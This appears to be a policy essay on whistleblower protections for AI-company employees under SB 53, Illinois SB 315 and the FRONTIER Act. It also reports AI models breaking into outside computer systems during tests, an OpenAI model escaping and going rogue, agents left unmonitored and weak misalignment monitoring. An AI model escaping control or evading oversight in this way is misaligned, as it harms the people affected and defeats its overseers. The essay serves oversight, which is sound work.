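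The executive order that has governed classified information since 2009 forbids officials to classify anything to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. Officials still classify too much, so such a ban is only a partial remedy. The AI laws contain no explicit ban of this kind, but the California and Illinois laws require a redaction to be "necessary" for a permitted purpose, which should have a similar effect. Sparing a company embarrassment is not a permitted purpose, so a redaction that does only that breaks the law.

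Employees are especially useful for checking redactions because they may know what the redacted text says. An engineer could tell the Attorney General that the redacted paragraph on page 12 contains a manager's opinion and no technical detail. That would be a report of a violation, which California protects for employees in any role, and an investigator could check it by requesting that page.

The FRONTIER Act would provide a formal review of redactions only in the reports that licensed outside verifiers would write about the very largest developers, not in companies' own transparency reports. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in, could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 30 days to decide. The bill does not specify what must happen after a redaction is found too broad.

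### Exemptions from public records requests

Anyone, including a company's rivals or a person planning an attack, can ask a government office for its records. The three measures protect different records.

| Record held by the government | SB 53 | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's incident report | Exempt | Exempt | No express exemption |
| A company's summary of internal risks | Exempt | Exempt | No express exemption |
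| A covered employee's report | Exempt | Probably exempt, despite a drafting error | No express exemption |
| An outside verifier's assessment | Not required by the law | Unredacted audit reports exempt | Exempt |

SB 315 cites the wrong section number. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from disclosure, but its whistleblower protections are in section 20, and section 30 deals with how the law fits with other duties. A court would probably understand what legislators meant, since no employee can make a report under section 30. But courts tend to read such exemptions narrowly, and an employee deciding whether to report shouldn't have to rely on a judge correcting the statute. Illinois could fix the error by changing "30" to "20".

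California's exemption applies only to reports that covered employees make under SB 53's whistleblower sections, so it does not cover a report from a training engineer who relies on the state's general whistleblower law. The Attorney General could probably still withhold that report as part of an investigation.

The gap in the FRONTIER Act is more serious. Its exemption covers only material submitted under section 5, on outside verification, but companies and the public submit incident reports under section 4. To withhold those reports, the Commerce Department would have to rely on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, such as those for confidential business information and law enforcement records. Neither clearly fits an employee's account of how a model helps with a weapon. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not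 use an exemption for personnel rules to withhold maps of where it stored explosives, though the Court left open whether another exemption applied. Congress could avoid a similar dispute by extending the bill's exemption to section 4.

Even a complete exemption only lets an office refuse a request. It doesn't prevent a theft, a leak or a court order.

### Trade-secret immunity and lawful dangers

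An employee who tells a regulator how a model was trained may be revealing a trade secret, for which the company could sue. Congress created an immunity in 2016. Section 1833(b), in the chapter of the U.S. Code on trade secrets, protects an individual from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if the disclosure meets both of these conditions:

1. It goes in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
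2. Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The section separately protects documents filed in court under seal. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* notes an interpretation, which the section's wording suggests, that the immunity applies even when a company sues under state law. The immunity also covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to tell.

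Suppose a company has broken no law, but an engineer there tells California's Attorney General how it trained its safeguards, because the method shows why they fail. SB 53 protects the engineer from dismissal if the engineer is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic. But section 1833(b) covers only suspected violations of law, so on its plain wording it gives the engineer no immunity for disclosing the trade secret.

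The gap is narrower in practice. The engineer needs only to suspect a violation, and a dangerous model is often inconsistent with something its developer has published. A report should therefore name the law that the employee thinks the company may have broken. Criminal charges are also unlikely, because theft of a trade secret requires intent to give an economic benefit to someone other than its owner. A civil suit is more likely. A California court might treat the suit itself as retaliation, but a state law cannot cancel a company's rights under federal trade-secret law.

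Congress could close the gap by extending section 1833(b) to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Employees would still have to report in confidence to an official or a lawyer, so the secret should not become public even if, as companies might object, a danger is easier to allege than a violation.

The immunity also does not apply to claims for breach of a non-disclosure agreement, which are a matter of contract, or excuse an employee who breaks into files they had no right to open. It does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so an engineer who sent training methods to the European AI Office would have no immunity. The same chapter of the Code punishes giving away trade secrets to benefit a foreign government with up to 15 years in prison. Prosecution for warning a friendly regulator would be unlikely, and the engineer could avoid the risk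 by leaving trade secrets out.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose an evaluator at a large frontier developer finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model in ten days, and its draft safety report rates the risk as low. The evaluator is a covered employee and decides to tell California's Attorney General.

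The Attorney General's staff must decide whether to act and where to look. They don't need to learn any biology to do that.

| | In the first report | Held back for a cleared reader |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The model passed the company's threshold for expert-level help, and the draft report states otherwise | The organism or technique, and the steps where the model helped |
| Its basis | Who ran and graded the test, and whether the answers went beyond public sources | The questions, answers and graders' notes |
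| Who holds the evidence | The test's number and date, and the team that keeps the log | The log |
| Urgency | The release date, and which managers know | Any method of getting past the safeguards |

The report could be as short as this:

> I test models at the company named above. On March 3, test 118 showed that an unreleased model crosses our threshold for expert-level help with biological weapons. I ran the test. Two biologists graded the answers and could not find equivalent help in public sources. The company's draft safety report puts the model below the threshold. I believe publishing that claim would violate SB 53's ban on false statements. The company plans to release the model on March 13. The evaluation team has the log. I have left out technical details and will discuss them only with someone qualified and authorised to hear them.

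The sentence about public sources matters because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. The test number makes the report easy to check. An official may receive many vague warnings about AI and biology, but can simply ask the company whether test 118 exists.

The test number also endangers the evaluator, since perhaps five people know about test 118. Writing "a test in early March" would be safer for the evaluator but would make it easier for the company to produce the wrong log. A lawyer can send the report without the evaluator's name, but the test number would still narrow the suspects to those few people.

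A cleared reader here is someone the government has vetted who also has the expertise to judge the evidence and a reason to see it, so a lawyer with a security clearance would not be enough. The best candidate may be a biologist at a federal laboratory, whom the state would have to borrow. SB 53 provides no procedure for this, and ten days is not long to arrange it. Meanwhile, the Attorney General's staff could call the company's lawyers and ask about test 118. That call alone might delay the release.

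If the company denied that the test took place, the evaluator might have to describe the questions and answers to the reader, preferably in person. Evaluators whose jobs give them access to the log could prepare for a dispute by including its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file, in the first report. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents of a long log, but if the company later hands over an altered version, that version's hash won't match the one in the report. A hash can't recover a log that the company has deleted.

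### Procedures for classified information

If the model had helped with a nuclear weapon, the evaluator would face much stricter rules. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it, and emailing it to a state lawyer could be a crime. Biology has no equivalent rule, so the evaluator could lawfully use ordinary email to send biological details that might help someone kill as many people. The precautions are therefore largely up to the evaluator.

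A 1998 law gives intelligence agency employees a way to report a serious problem to Congress without exposing secrets. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

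Secrecy can keep a warning from being heard even under these rules. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress past the seven-day deadline after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify. Congress received the complaint in September, after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed without revealing its contents. The officer had written most of it as an unclassified letter and put the sensitive material in a classified appendix, which made it easier to release.

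An AI law could borrow both the deadline and the warning to a second body. SB 53 has neither for reports to the Attorney General. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals each year, but these will leave out any employee report the office has not reviewed. California could require the office to assess each report within, say, 14 days, and to tell a designated legislative committee when a serious one remains unresolved. The committee could ask why nobody had acted without knowing which organism was involved.

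### Procedures for nuclear safety allegations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, is in some ways a closer model for AI, because most of the people who report to it work for private companies and most of what they report is not classified. NRC staff assess each allegation and decide whether to inspect the plant themselves or ask its operator to investigate. Before asking the operator, they remove the employee's name and consider whether the facts alone would identify the employee. They later write to the employee explaining what they found.

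Asking for Test 118 alone would pose the same problem as an allegation that only one shift of workers could have made. An investigator could partly hide the source by asking the company for every biological test from that month. The investigator would have more to read, but the request would not reveal which test prompted it. The NRC cannot promise complete anonymity either, since a court order or an urgent safety problem may force it to reveal a name.

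Safeguards Information is a legal category for nuclear plant security details, such as guard positions and weaknesses in a plant's defences. The material is not classified, but only people who need it and have passed a background check may see it, and the NRC can refuse to release it to the public. A similar category for AI would suit the evaluator's log because it would bind both officials and their outside experts. Congress would need to define it narrowly and forbid using it to avoid embarrassment, or companies would soon want it applied to every bad test result.

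### Third Opinion

An evaluator may be unsure whether a result is worrying enough to report, and may know nobody outside the company whom they can safely ask. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion for such cases in December 2024. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) says that users can consult independent experts anonymously without sharing confidential information. *Launching Third Opinion* adds that the service is free and does not help anyone pass confidential information to third parties.

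The process, set out in AIWI's *Third Opinion*, works as follows:

1. The insider submits a question through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The question must not reveal a secret, the insider or the company.
2. AIWI's staff help to refine it, sometimes in an anonymous call, and agree with the insider on which experts to approach.
3. The experts see the question only after promising confidentiality. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions.
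4. The insider decides what to do next. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

In the worked example, an employee is uneasy because their lab does not publish its test results. The employee's first question is whether "my lab" should publish them, which could reveal what the lab is doing. The refined question is which factors should determine whether any lab publishes such results, and what leading labs have done in the past.

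The evaluator could similarly ask how experts distinguish expert-level biological help from a good summary of a textbook. The reply might show whether the company's threshold is sensible, without the evaluator having to mention the model or its answers. The experts could not judge the actual test, though. A more specific question would get a better answer but be more likely to expose the evaluator. AIWI suggests asking whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could guess who wrote it.

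Answers can take several weeks, which is too slow for a release in ten days, although AIWI offers to try to speed up urgent cases. The founders also warn that a court could force them to hand over conversations they have not yet deleted. If someone is still worried afterwards, AIWI offers to find specialist organisations whose advice is legally privileged, which means a court normally can't make them reveal it. The evaluator should save any confidential details for a lawyer there, because neither SB 53 nor the trade-secret immunity lists outside technical experts as recipients.

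## Evidence on whether insiders reveal what official reports miss

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page account of how its models might cause a catastrophe, has a public version and a fuller internal one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has read the internal version, so this is a rare chance to learn what a company leaves out of a public report.

### What Anthropic's public report left out

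Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (roughly, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

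Anthropic's argument depends heavily on that monitoring. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company treats the absence of detected misbehaviour partly as evidence that there is little to detect. A month with no detections is reassuring if monitors catch nine bad acts in ten, but means very little if they catch only one. Someone who read only the public version would have reached the same overall conclusion as METR, but with too much confidence in one of the reasons for it.

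METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's public Risk Report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's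 early warning threshold.

An employee who knew the figure of 1.97 could have argued that the public sentence was misleading, but not that it was simply false, because 1.97 is less than two.

Anthropic gave METR access, so METR was not a whistleblower. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviews are good evidence that a company's internal documents can change an expert's view of its public ones, but only indirect evidence that an employee would bring such documents to an authority. An evaluator with this much access may also leave less for employees to reveal. METR (2026) found an error as small as one missing survey answer counted as negative in Anthropic's February report. METR judged the evidence in that report inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later.

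Companies also publish things that embarrass them. The August report disclosed that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other unflattering admissions, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Given these admissions, the report's omissions are unlikely to come from an attempt to hide everything bad, but Anthropic could still have left out something worse.

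### Dangers that employees had not noticed

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because a setup error had connected them to the internet. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed others, and it found a fourth break-in, from January, only in August, while collecting material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

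In this case, an outside request for records exposed something that insiders had not revealed in the eight months they could have done so. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against several AI companies, alleges that OpenAI was also slow to notice its July escape, discovering it only days after it happened.

As models do more of their work in transcripts that no person reads, employees will probably be unaware of more of what the models do. Whistleblower protection can help indirectly, but only if an employee notices that nobody is checking the transcripts and reports it.

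### Facts that AI insiders have revealed

Since 2024, insiders at AI companies have exposed several specific facts that the companies had not published, nearly always through journalists.

One example is Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft's Bing. Microsoft first denied his account. After The New York Times published it in June 2024, the company acknowledged that it had run a small test with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that a safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed the test beforehand.

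The next month, the Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. Two people familiar with the incident described it to the newspaper.

Also in July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. Outsiders could not have learned about the schedule from a list of test scores.

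In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Reuters did not identify who supplied it, so the source may not have been an employee.

Insiders can therefore reveal what companies omit, and in three of these cases the company confirmed at least the central facts or had already told its own staff. But journalists tend to publish the leaks they can confirm, so the cases can't show how often insiders are right. The cases also provide little direct support for SB 53, which does not explicitly protect disclosures to journalists. No AI company employee is publicly known to have used a protected channel to tell an authority about a catastrophic danger missing from a safety report. Confidential channels would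 hide such a disclosure if they worked properly, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

More recent disclosures have been about opinions as much as facts. In November 2026, Axios described disputes within OpenAI and Anthropic over whether their unreleased models were becoming too powerful to release safely. Axios drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). Some wanted all training of new models to stop, while others expected people to remain in control. An investigator could learn from these accounts that the models exist and worry the people who work with them, but would still need to find out what the models had done.

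Google DeepMind researchers have asked to be released from their non-disclosure agreements so that they can discuss AI risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The request suggests that they have something to say, although it could be a general opinion that they want to share without legal review.

### Warnings on resignation

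Public resignations have attracted more attention than any of these disclosures but revealed fewer new facts. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February with warnings about risk. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly.

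David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more revealing, because Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team and would have known better than almost anyone what the company's reports omitted. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care" needed and should learn from nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, which was already public. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

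The essay contains no previously undisclosed test results. As with the 2024 Right to Warn letter, outsiders can't tell whether Robinson knew of none or knew of some that confidentiality terms covered. Investigators can still use such warnings to learn whom to call. Robinson could presumably tell the California Attorney General which meetings to ask about, even if a newspaper could not print the answer.

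### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There are no good figures on how many AI employees would use a protected channel. AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders, and *Call on AI companies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One said that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using the system would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

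The published account gives no sample size, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may distrust their employers more than most. Still, the second insider's fear is sensible, because a manager can leave someone off the next interesting project without creating much evidence of retaliation. Another reason for distrust is that, according to Transformer, reports at OpenAI go through the legal team that would defend the company in a dispute.

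AIWI has designed a larger survey of AI employees, covering what might worry them, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. To exclude impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, and looks for contradictory responses. The survey could still attract mostly people who are already interested in whistleblowing. A company could get more representative results by surveying its entire staff and publishing the findings, if employees believed the survey was anonymous.

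Four companies told the Future of Life Institute that their policies protect reports made in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. These answers are a poor substitute for independent evidence, because a policy doesn't help employees who have never heard of it.

There is also no public count of reports under SB 53. The Attorney General's first annual totals are due in 2027, according to the National Law Review, and journalists can't request the underlying reports.

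The first totals will be hard to interpret, because zero reports could mean that companies are safe, that employees are afraid, or that internal channels solve the problems first. More useful figures would be how many reports contained information the company had not given the state, and how many of those proved accurate. The Attorney General could publish both without identifying anyone, at least once there were more than a handful of reports.

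### What fraud research found

The data on corporate fraud are much better. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17 percent of detections, auditors with 10 percent and the SEC with 7 percent. Employees exposed more frauds than either of the two groups whose job included looking for them, although most cases came to light in other ways.

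Among the employees whom the researchers could name, 82 percent alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties for coming forward. The employees' share of detections did not rise after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began to protect them in 2002. This suggests that job protection alone may not do much, but the sample includes only a couple of years under the new law, when the Labor Department was dismissing most complaints.

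These figures cover only frauds that were caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many were not. Andersen's former clients all had to find new auditors, who examined their books with unusual suspicion. From what those auditors found, the economists estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light, even with employees, auditors, journalists and regulators all looking.

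Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined more than a million internal hotline reports by employees of US public companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements over the next three years. The hotlines may not have caused the difference, since better-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. But the result is evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company, which matters when interpreting California's totals.

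There is less evidence on protection itself. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers complained more about workplace safety when their state raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. The finding supports the general idea that people report more when they have less to lose, although unemployment benefits would hardly affect AI engineers, who are much better paid.

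*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment comparing a rule that protected anyone who claimed to believe in wrongdoing with a stricter one that required evidence. The looser rule produced more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones, and the people playing prosecutors responded by investigating less. The stricter rule reduced this problem. SB 53's "reasonable cause" standard lies between the two. Students playing for small sums may behave differently from engineers with careers at stake, but real prosecutors also seem likely to investigate less when more reports are fraudulent.

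### Cash rewards

Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes a fraud on the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to rewards.

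Later studies come closer to isolating the effect of whistleblower rewards. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, compared regions where court rulings had made these rewards easier or harder to win. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak claims. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to the SEC's reward programme with others whose employees could already earn similar rewards under state law. They estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies.

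Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act provides for rewards, and copying the SEC's formula would not do much for AI safety. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, if they exceed $1 million. Reporting a danger that involves no violation of the law would earn nothing, because there would be no penalty. Even for a false statement under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million, and 30 percent of that is $300,000, or about half a year's median pay for an Anthropic engineer.

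Securities law might pay far more. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, raising over $81 billion. An employee who shows that the company misled investors about a safety problem could now seek an SEC reward based on a very large fine, as well as job protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. Rewards would then go to people who can describe a danger as fraud, which leaves out some of the most important dangers.

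Companies worry that rewards draw employees away from internal channels. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns clients that the Justice Department's reward programme can set off a race to report. A company gets credit for reporting misconduct that prosecutors don't yet know about, so both the company and the employee have reason to report first. This may be healthy in fraud cases, but when the concern is a dangerous model, it could delay a report to the manager best placed to act. Congress could avoid this by letting employees keep their claim to a reward while the company responds.

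### Nuclear plants and aircraft

The NRC receives a few hundred allegations about nuclear safety a year and substantiates a minority of them. An agency with inspectors at every plant can manage that number. The allegations also suggest that people will report technical dangers, as well as theft and fraud, if there is a specialised regulator to report them to.

Even a well-chosen recipient can fail to act on a report. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, realised that its operator was routinely moving all the reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool at once, contrary to the plant's licence. He pressed the company for more than a year and took his case to the NRC, which acted publicly only after he filed a petition in 1995. The NRC's inspector general later found that its staff had known about the practice for years. Galatis could at least cite a licence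 violation, but an AI engineer worried about a lawful danger would have no such violation to cite.

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early because of an ambiguous instruction and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier but had reported it only within United. The government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

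Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. If a report concerns an unintentional violation and arrives within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will normally waive the penalty. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports have prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

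Most of these people report their own mistakes and accuse nobody, so they are not whistleblowers in the usual sense. AI companies could use a similar reporting system for near misses, such as a test environment accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic's four break-ins all involved the same outside evaluation partner, and a shared system might have warned other developers. But removing names protects pilots much better than it would protect AI employees, because there are many thousands of pilots, while only five people may know about an AI test.

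### Why AI is a harder case

Fraud leaves records, so an investigator can usually establish what happened, for example by comparing invoices with deliveries. Some reports from AI company employees can also be checked against records, such as reports that a company ignored a failed test, misdescribed a result or never ran an evaluation it promised. The evidence from finance is fairly encouraging for reports of this kind.

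If an employee forecasts that a model is likely to escape control within a year and it doesn't, the employee may have been wrong, or the company may have been lucky or taken precautions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on those tests. METR's reviews illustrate the difficulty, since METR could find a company's evidence inadequate and still accept its conclusion.

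The incentives differ too. A fraud usually enriches a few executives at others' expense, whereas AI staff own shares in the company whose product they would be reporting. Many also believe a more careless company would replace theirs. But some joined because they worry about catastrophe, which might make them readier to speak than the average accountant. Applying the 17 percent figure to AI would therefore be a guess.

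### How many people need to know

A simple calculation helps assess the common worry that companies will respond to whistleblower laws by telling fewer people about dangerous results. If *n* people know about a hazard and each independently reports it with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
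|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 4% | 34% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% |

Suppose ten people know about a hazard and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If a law raises this to 10 percent, the chance that the state hears about the hazard rises from 18 to 65 percent. If the company then restricts the results to three people, the chance falls to 27 percent, which undoes most of the gain but is still higher than before the law. To cancel the gain, the company would have to let only one person know, which is hardly practical for a large test.

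A weaker law could backfire. If protection only doubles each person's chance of reporting, to 4 percent, restricting knowledge to three people lowers the state's chance of receiving a report from the original 18 percent to 12. Roughly, a law that makes each person five times as likely to report still helps unless the number of people who know falls to a fifth or less. These percentages are invented, but the comparison suggests that weak protection is the most likely to backfire.

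The assumption of independence is doubtful. People on one team hear the same reassurance from the same manager, hold the same kind of equity and may have signed the same contract. Suppose that in half of all teams each person has a 20 percent chance of reporting, and in the other half nobody would ever report. The average is still 10 percent, but ten people now give only a 45 percent chance of a report, down from 65. Three people give 24 percent, down from 27. If colleagues tend to stay silent together, the chance of a report depends less on how many of them know, so restricting knowledge to fewer people reduces that chance by less.

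Each person may also wait for someone else to act. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students overheard what sounded like a seizure. Of those who believed that they alone could hear it, 85 percent sought help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each have an independent 31 percent chance of seeking help, the chance that at least one does is 84 percent, so the extra listeners seem to have made help almost no more likely. The groups were small, however, and the students risked nothing by seeking help.

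Small groups have the opposite problem, because the company can easily work out who reported. If three people know and fear of being identified halves each one's chance of reporting from 10 to 5 percent, the chance that at least one reports falls from about 27 to 14 percent. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in AI companies.

Restricting access to test results would also hurt the company, because the engineer who could explain why a safeguard fails may never see the failure. Companies have good security reasons to limit access to model weights and dangerous answers, but much weaker reasons to hide the fact that a test failed. A regulator could watch for such restrictions by asking who received each test result and whether fewer people received results after the law took effect.

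### False alarms

Open reporting channels attract poor reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The agency can cope because it has dedicated staff to sort tips, but a state office with a few AI specialists could not.

AI companies have far fewer employees than the SEC has potential informants, so sincere mistakes are the more likely problem. Suppose a company runs 200 tests a year, and two of them reveal a serious hazard. Ten people see each result, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting a real hazard and a 0.1 percent chance of reporting a harmless result by mistake. The state would hear about 1.3 real hazards and two false alarms a year. Most of the alarms would be false even though each employee is a hundred times more likely to report a given real hazard than a given harmless result.

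That would still be worthwhile, because an investigator can check three or four reports per company per year, and finding one real catastrophic hazard would justify many wasted weeks. The tradeoff is much worse if false alarms regularly delay releases or leak to the press, which is a reason to let investigators ask questions before they announce anything. It is also worse if employees report disputed forecasts as readily as failed tests, because officials may never learn which forecasts were wrong.

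### When cautious staff leave

The average chance of reporting can hide large differences between people. Suppose ten people know about a hazard. Eight each have a 2 percent chance of reporting it, and the other two, who are unusually cautious, each have a 40 percent chance. The chance of at least one report is 69 percent. If the cautious two resign in protest and the company replaces them with people like the other eight, the chance drops to 18 percent.

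A resignation may therefore give the public a general warning now but deprive it of a later report. That could be worthwhile if the warning changes the company's behaviour or leads legislators to act, and nobody has a duty to keep working on something they consider wrong. Former staff can also report what they learned before they left, but companies replace their models every few months, so that knowledge soon concerns models that are no longer the most dangerous.

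Protection could persuade some of these people to stay. An engineer who trusts the Attorney General to look into a bad test result can report it instead of resigning. If no one replies to the report, the engineer may see resignation as the only way left to be heard.
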